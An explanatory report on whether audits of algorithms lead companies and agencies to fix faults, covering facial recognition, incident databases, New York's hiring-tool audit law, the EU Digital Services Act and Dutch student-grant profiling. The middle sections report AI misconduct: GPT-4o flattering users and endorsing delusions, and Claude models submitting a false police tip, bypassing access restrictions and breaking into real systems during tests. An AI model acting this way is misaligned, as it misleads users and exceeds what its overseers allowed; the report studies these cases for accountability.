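The improvement was largest for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. This is also weaker evidence of a response to the audit than it seems, because the products made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men that almost any general improvement in the software would have narrowed the gap.

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Microsoft described how it had changed its training data and testing. The audit seems at least to have made the problem a higher priority for them. Naming three competitors at once may have helped, since none of them would want to be the last to respond.

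The repair was also narrow, because it only covered guessing a person's gender. Checking whether two photographs show the same person is a different task, and it matters more to someone whom the police might wrongly identify. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on this task and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

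IBM's efforts also created a new problem. To train fairer systems, it built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs posted on Flickr. The people who posted them could not have agreed to this use. In June 2020, after protests over racial equity in the US, IBM left the facial recognition market. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it, and Amazon paused police use for at least a year. The companies had fixed an error rate two years earlier, but now they were under pressure over whether police should have the product at all.

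### What happens after other audits

Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to what audits usually achieve. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of them about auditing as a practice, and examined work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and government bodies. They counted almost any documented consequence of an audit, including press coverage, and still concluded that audits of AI don't consistently lead to changes such as a product recall, a redesign or a new policy.

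| Who did the audit | Consequences that Birhane and colleagues found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear, occasionally a reform | Researchers withdrew the image dataset 80 Million Tiny Images |
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms | An algorithm for allocating livers, which favoured rich, urban patients, came to an end |
| Campaign groups | Lawsuits, moratoriums, bans | The Electronic Frontier Foundation won a student's lawsuit against Proctorio, which monitors online exams |
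| Regulators | Fines, new standards | The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unstated | HireVue said it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a formal complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission |

Birhane and colleagues found that journalism had the most impact. Reporters' investigations also contributed to the settlement over Meta's housing ads. However, the comparison is lopsided, because it is between two of the most prominent investigative outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, and hundreds of conference papers by academics both well known and obscure. A sample of ordinary newspaper stories about algorithms might show much less impact. The academic search also left out general science journals such as *Science*, so it missed at least one audit that led a company to start work on a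 repair, the health-care study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

Many of the academic auditors weren't trying to get anything fixed. Among the papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, only 14% used the word "accountability" in the abstract. Birhane and colleagues observe that academic auditors mostly aim to publish a paper and rarely attach specific demands to their findings. If nobody asks a company to change something, its inaction doesn't show that it would have refused.

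The survey also doesn't give a repair rate. Birhane and colleagues recorded the consequences they could find but didn't check whether each fault was still there. Their list mixes repairs with other outcomes, such as fines. If a company is fined for what it did with children's data, someone still has to check what it does with the data now.

### When companies drop an algorithm

Some companies respond by abandoning the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and public bodies, and found that 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned, most of them voluntarily. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years.

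The 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases from many different fields that had enough public information to reconstruct what happened, which favours famous disputes. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned even if only one of the places using it had stopped. One of the 24 was PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur. Los Angeles police stopped using it, and within about a month the company had changed its name to Geolitica. Public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of other cities. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of its prediction software going. A deployer can protect its own public by dropping a product, but the provider can still sell it elsewhere.

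Consumer products tended to be withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on other people. Chatbot users can see what the chatbot wrote and complain, but job applicants may not know that software scored their applications. Stand-alone products were also easier to remove than software that other processes depended on.

Few owners went back to help the people already affected. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that abandoned an algorithm after using it left its past decisions in place. They knew of no employer that had rescreened rejected CVs, for example. Most owners paid no compensation, and none made amends for non-financial harms such as distress. Similarly, in the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, withdrawal was much more common than compensation.

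Repairs also became harder to follow when the conversation moved out of public view. Colin Madland, whose posts exposed Twitter's cropping, had noticed that Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin. When his tweet spread widely, Zoom replied and invited him to a call. He came away believing the company was serious about the problem. Other users couldn't know what Zoom had promised, so they couldn't check whether it followed through.

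### How often companies respond at all

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) covers a broader set of failures, most of which no auditor had examined. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, which contained 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in March 2025. The database's founders hoped companies would explain their failures so that others could avoid repeating them, as happens in aviation. Since 2023 its editors have labelled reports that contain a response from the company responsible.

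Richards and colleagues read the 163 labelled reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only 5 were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, politicians and others, or quotes that a journalist had asked for. Some of the people quoted shifted the blame. For example, after the University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model to suit their own practices.

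Even the official statements contained little that another developer could use. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist and sexist messages within a day of its 2016 launch. Google published another after its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn and improve, but according to Richards and colleagues, they didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

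Clear responsibility did little to prompt a response. In 45% of all incidents, the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it was clear who was responsible, but these incidents made up only 33% of those with a labelled response. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to individuals. Microsoft answered the Tay incident with a blog post, but opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation.

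These numbers reflect how the database is compiled more than how companies behave. The database relies on news stories, almost all in English, that volunteers choose to submit, and a handful of people have supplied hundreds of reports each. If a company posted a full explanation on its website and nobody submitted it, the incident would appear to have no response. A company could also fix a fault without making a statement, as IBM could have done in 2018. The study is good evidence that companies rarely explain themselves where others can learn from it, but poor evidence of how often they fix faults.

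### Companies that study their own products

Outsiders learn more when a company publishes its own tests. After users complained about Twitter's automatic cropping in 2020, the company said it would give priority to fixing the bias. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), a paper by its researchers, confirmed that the software treated groups differently and traced part of the problem to how it chose a crop. The software scored every point in a picture for how likely it was to attract attention, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.49, the crop would centre on the first every time, so a tiny difference in scores could cause a large difference in who appeared.

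The researchers recommended getting rid of this kind of cropping rather than trying to make the scores more equal, because users would still have no control over how they appeared. Twitter largely followed that advice in May 2021. This is one of the clearest examples of a company finding a fault in its own product, publishing the evidence and acting on it, though the public had found the fault first.

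Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and a week later the company laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team, which had done this sort of work. The cropping repair could survive the layoffs because Twitter had removed the algorithm, leaving nothing to maintain. A repair that needed someone to compare results across groups every month might have lapsed without any announcement.

Airbnb has kept measuring for longer. In 2020 it began using Project Lighthouse, a system it developed with civil rights and privacy groups to find out whether guests' experiences differ by perceived race. Perceived race is the relevant measure because a host who discriminates is reacting to a name or a photograph. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the company's anti-discrimination team, set out a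 method for comparing how often hosts accept different groups of guests. Outside reviewers, including researchers at Harvard's Data Privacy Lab and the audit firm ORCAA, commented on it.

Protecting guests' privacy can make gaps in booking success harder to measure. Airbnb anonymises the data so that its analysts can't connect a perceived race with a particular guest, but removing too much detail can hide a real gap. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company has used simulations to test whether it could still measure a gap accurately after anonymising the data.

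Airbnb has shown that an organisation can measure a sensitive disparity repeatedly without keeping a list of everyone's race. The council with the fraud tool, which had no record of whose wages varied, could learn from this. Airbnb promised not to enforce its copyright in the 2022 paper, to encourage others to copy the method. Both papers are about measurement, which would help Airbnb verify a repair, but they don't establish that any particular change to the site made it easier for Black guests to book a room.

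### A four-day repair at OpenAI

Companies that sell general-purpose models can change a product for hundreds of millions of people overnight, so faults and repairs spread quickly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

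By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which traces the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked useful separately. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main score, which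 had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

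After that, the repair went about as well as anyone could hope. The company had three advantages that the council lacked. It had built the model and also ran the service, so it couldn't wait for somebody else to act. It still had the old version, and users could see the fault for themselves.

OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes go further than the statements Richards and colleagues complained about, because they address why the company missed the fault. But they were promises, made four days after the rollback began, and OpenAI didn't arrange for an outsider to confirm that it had kept them. Its account also included nothing for people who had already acted on the model's bad advice.

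### A false tip to the police

Anthropic took much longer to begin its repair. On 18 July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent and carry out tasks for randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the message as spam and no investigator received it.

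Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

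Anthropic also took two steps to prevent a repeat. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Medical-device makers would call this containment, and it should work well while it lasts, since a model can't submit a form to a website it can't reach. But some of the actions happened during Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude, which the restriction on evaluations doesn't cover. The second step, changing the model's training to make such behaviour less likely, is closer to correcting the cause. Its success will be harder to judge, because that requires observing how often later models do the same thing once they have web access again.

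The worst part of the case is the 81-day delay, during which the police had no chance to look for the tip themselves. Little harm came of it, but the company couldn't have known that in July, and a more convincing message might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

An earlier episode suggests that preparing records for an outside reviewer can help a company find such faults sooner. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of what the models had done. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the search had missed some. METR hadn't yet examined the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the missed records contained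 a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

### Quiet fixes and quiet failures

All of this evidence comes from cases that somebody chose to publish, which can distort the picture in either direction. Suppose companies fix a share $f$ of the faults that audits find. Let $a$ be the chance that the public hears about a fix, and $b$ the chance that it hears about a failure to fix. The share of publicly known cases that end in a fix is then

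$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

Outsiders can misjudge how often companies fix what audits find, because fixes and failures to fix may become public at different rates. For example, companies might fix 40 of 100 faults that audits find. If half the fixes but only a tenth of the failures become public, outsiders will know of 20 fixes and 6 failures, and will conclude that companies fix 77% of faults. If companies instead disclose only a tenth of their fixes and reporters expose half the failures, outsiders will know of 4 fixes and 30 failures, and will put the figure at 12%.

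A company that says nothing after an audit may have fixed the problem or ignored it. It has good reason to fix a discriminatory product quietly, because announcing the fix would mean admitting that the product had discriminated and might invite a lawsuit. It has equally good reason to keep quiet about a finding it has decided to ignore. Confidentiality can hide either decision. Birhane and colleagues note that Luminos.Law, a law firm offering AI audits, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", and they could find few results from the consultancies they examined.

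An incident database over-represents failures, since a fault that a company fixed before anyone noticed would never make the news. Company reports probably over-represent successful fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic both described embarrassing mistakes, but OpenAI's was already public, and Anthropic chose which details of its own to release. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check its view that the impact was minimal.

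Auditors also choose systems they can access. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits and found that 25 examined search engines, 12 advertising and 8 recommendation systems. Researchers can test most of these from an ordinary computer. Their makers also care about their public reputation, so they may respond faster than a firm that sells fraud scores to councils. Little is known about how such firms respond to unwelcome findings.

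For a fairer estimate of how often companies fix what audits find, researchers would list the findings before anyone knew how the companies would respond. They would then repeat every test after a fixed period, including the tests of companies that had said nothing. Raji and Buolamwini did this for three companies and one kind of software, using a set of photographs and ordinary customer access. For a system that outsiders can't query, someone would first have to make the company give researchers access.

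## Do compulsory audits lead to fixes?

A law can require audits of systems that researchers cannot test. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit of software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The New York law doesn't require anyone to fix the problems an audit finds, while the EU law requires a platform to respond in writing to its auditor's recommendations.

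### What New York measures

The New York law dates from 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

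The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

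The ratio for men is 1. At 0.8, the tool only just avoids the warning level set by the "four-fifths rule" in the US employment guidelines. But this is a rule of thumb, and with so few applicants, chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The women's rate is 0.92 times the men's, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's interview rate is 0.43 times the men's.

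Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the result, keep using the tool and still comply. The law's supporters hoped that published results would lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers would then want fairer ones. The law's duties fall only on employers, who usually rent the software. If an audit exposes a fault in the model, the employer has to persuade the vendor to fix it.

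Publishing a bad result is also risky, because other laws against employment discrimination still apply and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the audit as evidence. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) put the theoretical maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a low ratio might decide that hiding the audit is safer than posting it.

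### Most employers posted nothing

Wright and colleagues looked for audits in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
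| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but the study can't show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool. It might use one and not know about the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also be withholding an audit, or have posted one where the students didn't find it. Employers can also send notices to candidates by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for any jobs.

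The largest uncertainty comes from the law's scope. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Employers make that judgement themselves, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

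The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest change in practice the study found, but it isn't a fix. The company kept the tools for applicants elsewhere, and nobody reported whether the tools were biased or whether the method it used in New York instead was any fairer.

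The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, or it may have hidden the result.

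### What the auditors saw

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), the companion study, is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it a poor auditing regime. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always awful but has to come before better ones.

Auditors commonly had trouble getting data, often because the vendor held it and had no legal duty to cooperate. Some auditors had to press vendors hard, and non-disclosure agreements blocked others. The rules also left plenty of room for manipulation. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no record of applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half female.

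Five of the 16 interviewees advised clients on how to reduce bias, in addition to doing the audit. Others refused because they thought an auditor who gives advice is no longer independent. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from claiming they must have sent the wrong data to acceptance.

These interviews suggest that some employers may have repaired their tools privately. Groves and colleagues didn't test the tools before and after the advice, so they couldn't confirm that any employer did. Auditors who sell advice also have a reason to believe it works. The researchers concluded that the law had led to some useful conversations inside companies but had failed to protect applicants.

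### 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had identified 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That seems to contradict the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, but the two figures count different things. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each on average. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they fell at random, the chance that a report with 30 ratios contained at least one would be

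$$1-(1-0.023)^{30} \approx 0.5$$

An employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8, even if a critic can rightly call the few lower ones a warning sign. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, the low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women overall.

Even these figures rest on incomplete data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these people outnumbered everyone else. The law requires auditors to state how many there were but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Let $a$ be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, $s$ the number of those whom the tool selected, and $x$ the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants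 belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie somewhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Missing data on a small share of applicants could reverse an audit's result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75, below the warning level. If all 20 were women the tool advanced, the rate for women would be 65 out of 120, or 54.2%, and men would be the disadvantaged group.

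The researchers applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that all the missing people are unlikely to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. In the example above, 10 of the 20 would be women, and even if the tool rejected all 10, the ratio would be 0.82, still above the threshold. A ratio slightly above 0.8 therefore deserves little confidence when many people are missing, though the calculation doesn't show that any particular tool discriminates.

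Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats people.

The law also lets employers pool their data with other companies that use the same tool. An audit on an employer's website may therefore include few or none of that employer's own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to share some underlying results. If one of these companies changed its pass mark to treat applicants more fairly, the pooled ratio might barely change. The ratio might also look acceptable while one company's choices were excluding people.

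### Why the second audit doesn't verify a fix

Yearly audits should work as follow-up audits. If a tool's ratio rose from 0.7 in 2023 to 0.85 in 2024, a reader might reasonably hope that someone had improved the tool.

In practice, one year's audit can rarely be compared with the next year's. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to cover the same data period as the previous year's, so they couldn't have shown whether anything had been fixed. Others mixed old data with new. The researchers also noticed employers and auditors replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost to anyone who hadn't saved a copy.

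Many reports didn't give a version number for the tool. A rise from 0.7 to 0.85 could equally come from a better model, a different mix of applicants or a different group of employers in the pool. To tell which, a reader would need to know what the employer had changed, and the law doesn't require the employer to record that.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend several inexpensive improvements, including a central public collection of audits, a rule against overwriting old reports, and a version number for every tool. These would make it much easier to see whether a bad ratio improved, but employers would still have no duty to improve it.

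### The city's enforcement

DCWP was never well placed to make up for these weaknesses. Its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had received few complaints about the law and favoured an "education-first approach".

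In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

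The fullest summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. DCWP had found the 32 companies in lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published an audit. The potential violations therefore all came from companies that had at least tried to comply, and the count does not measure how many employers ignored the law entirely.

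DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Misrouted calls partly explain the low number. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, the helpline misrouted 75% of them, so they never reached DCWP. It told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

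DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't reassuring, because it had mostly waited for complaints and rarely looked for violations itself. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the law did allow proactive enforcement. The Comptroller also found that when DCWP did act, it didn't check whether companies had fixed the problem.

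The Comptroller's report was itself an audit, and DCWP accepted most of its recommendations but declined the parts that matter most. It agreed to ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better reviews of bias audits and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations that don't depend on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become stricter. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

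### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine became commissioner of DCWP in early 2026, with more money and a reputation for tough enforcement. In May, Levine told the council that the agency would have a budget of about $78.5 million and authority to employ 561 people, more than ever before (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Levine listed actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a car dealer, among others, but none under Local Law 144.

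Companies have reason to expect more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised businesses to list their automated hiring tools in case the agency investigates. Still, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public.

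Lawmakers have mostly added new bodies and studies. A bill introduced in May would create an office within DCWP to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, though Hoodline notes that the office couldn't impose penalties itself. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans to amend the chapter of city rules that covers hiring tools, but that chapter also covers consumer protection in general, so the audit rules may not change. The Comptroller has moved on to city agencies' own use of AI. None of this would make an employer repair or withdraw a tool with a low impact ratio.

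### Answering the auditor under EU law

The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring a response to the audit. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check whether these services meet the Act's duties, such as letting users report illegal content, explaining why they removed a post, and assessing the risks they pose to the public. Groves and colleagues expected that these audits might often use methods like those in New York.

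| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have the audit | Employers using a covered hiring tool | The largest platforms and search engines |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Usually the employer | The platform |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | Whether the platform meets its duties under the Act |
| Standard to meet | None | The duties themselves |
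| Response to a bad result | None | A written implementation report |
| What the public can see | A summary of the latest audit | The audit and the response, except confidential parts |
| Penalty for leaving the fault in place | None under this law | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, if the European Commission finds a breach |

Under Article 37 of the Act, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an *audit implementation report* setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to deal with the fault. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

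Suppose an auditor finds that a platform's button for reporting illegal content doesn't work on some phones, and recommends a repair within three months. The platform must either promise to make the repair or refuse and explain that it will add a reporting form instead. A New York employer, by contrast, can publish an audit's findings and carry on without comment. Readers of the platform's response will know which repair to look for, and the next year's auditor can test the button.

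A platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations, but refusing one isn't in itself a breach if the platform justifies the refusal. The Commission can punish the underlying fault, but only after investigating and proving a breach. Unless the Commission acts, a platform could disagree with its auditor every year and suffer only embarrassment.

### Reading one audit against the next

The first of these audit reports came out in late 2024, so auditors have now examined the same duties more than once. A count of failed duties in a single year can't reveal how many faults platforms repaired. For that, someone has to take each fault from one audit, find the promised measure in the implementation report, and look up the same duty in the next audit. The result still needs careful reading:

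| The next audit of the same duty | It may mean that | But it may also mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no fault | The platform repaired it | The auditor used an easier test |
| Finds the same fault | The platform broke its promise | The repair came partway through the audited year |
| Finds a different fault | The repair was incomplete or caused a new problem | The auditor looked more closely than before |

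The next audited year may already have begun by the time a platform receives its audit and writes its response. If the repair then takes six months, the next auditor could correctly report that the platform failed its duty for much of that year, even though the button now works. A third audit would be a fairer test of whether the repair lasted.

Audit results are easiest to compare from year to year when the duty is exact, such as providing a reporting button that works. The Act also requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks, such as harm to children or to elections, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a platform had done enough. If a platform replaces its auditor, a different opinion might reflect the new auditor's judgement rather than a change in the product.

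A positive audit also doesn't prove that users are better off. In the example of the reporting button, it would show that people can now send reports, but not that the platform acts on them. It wouldn't help anyone whose report didn't get through the year before. Users can seek compensation under a separate article of the Act if they know that the fault affected them.

The EU regime is much better designed than New York's for tracing repairs, because it leaves a public record of each fault the auditor raised and what the platform promised to do about it. But implementation reports record only promises, so they don't establish that platforms fix more faults than New York's employers do.

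New York could adopt the most useful part of this without setting a pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6, for example, would have to state in writing whether it will change the tool, stop using it or keep it, and why. The next audit would have to use the same measure on the employer's own recent applicants, with last year's result printed beside the new one. An employer could still keep a biased tool, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could find the written decision. Some employers would respond by deciding that the law doesn't cover their tools, so the city would also have to give employers less discretion over whether they are covered.

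## What happened after audits of government algorithms?

Public agencies leave better records of what happened after an audit than employers or online platforms do. Ministers must answer questions in parliament, courts publish their rulings, and state auditors sometimes check later what an agency did with their advice. These records let readers follow a few cases from the first finding to the repayment of the people affected, though some of that repayment is still years away.

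### The Dutch student grant checks

Students in the Netherlands can get a grant for living away from their parents, and some claim it while still living at home. DUO, the government's student finance agency, used a risk profile to look for them from 2012 to June 2023, after pilots that began in 2009. The education minister explained the process to parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). Software gave each student points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted the students into six risk categories. DUO's staff chose whom to visit from the resulting list. An outside firm made the visits, and DUO could demand the money back and add a fine.

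In June 2023, the Higher Education Press Agency, working with Investico, NOSop3 and the newspaper *Trouw*, revealed that DUO's checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, according to Delta's *€2,000 in compensation for discrimination by DUO*. The minister stopped the profiling immediately, and DUO switched to checking a random sample.

In a later formal investigation, the consulting firm PwC found that the ministry and DUO had never properly evaluated the process and had done too little about earlier warnings. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral process had disadvantaged some groups. According to the IT news site Computable, the data protection authority also found direct discrimination, because DUO had no objective justification for its three criteria.

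DUO could probably have found this out years earlier, because it had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. When researchers later used those samples to test the profile, age and level of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance from the parents' home had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.

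A later study by the research group Algorithm Audit used national statistics on students' backgrounds, which hadn't been available to PwC. The software had labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. The check by DUO's staff should have been a safeguard, but it made the bias worse, because staff then picked these students for home visits six times as often. The study found no sign that individual officials did this deliberately. Their working instructions may explain part of it, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

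### Paying the students back

On 29 October 2024, a Dutch court overturned DUO's decision against one student, ruling that the agency had obtained its evidence unlawfully because the selection was biased. The minister expected to lose the other cases for the same reason, and announced thirteen days after the ruling that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk profile since 2012.

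About 10,000 students will benefit. Only about 80 of them still had a case running, and 23 more people had asked DUO to reopen a closed one, so helping only those who complained would have reached about 1% of the total. Some of the students had cheated, but DUO will repay them too, because the home visits were its only evidence and it can't now establish where somebody lived in 2015.

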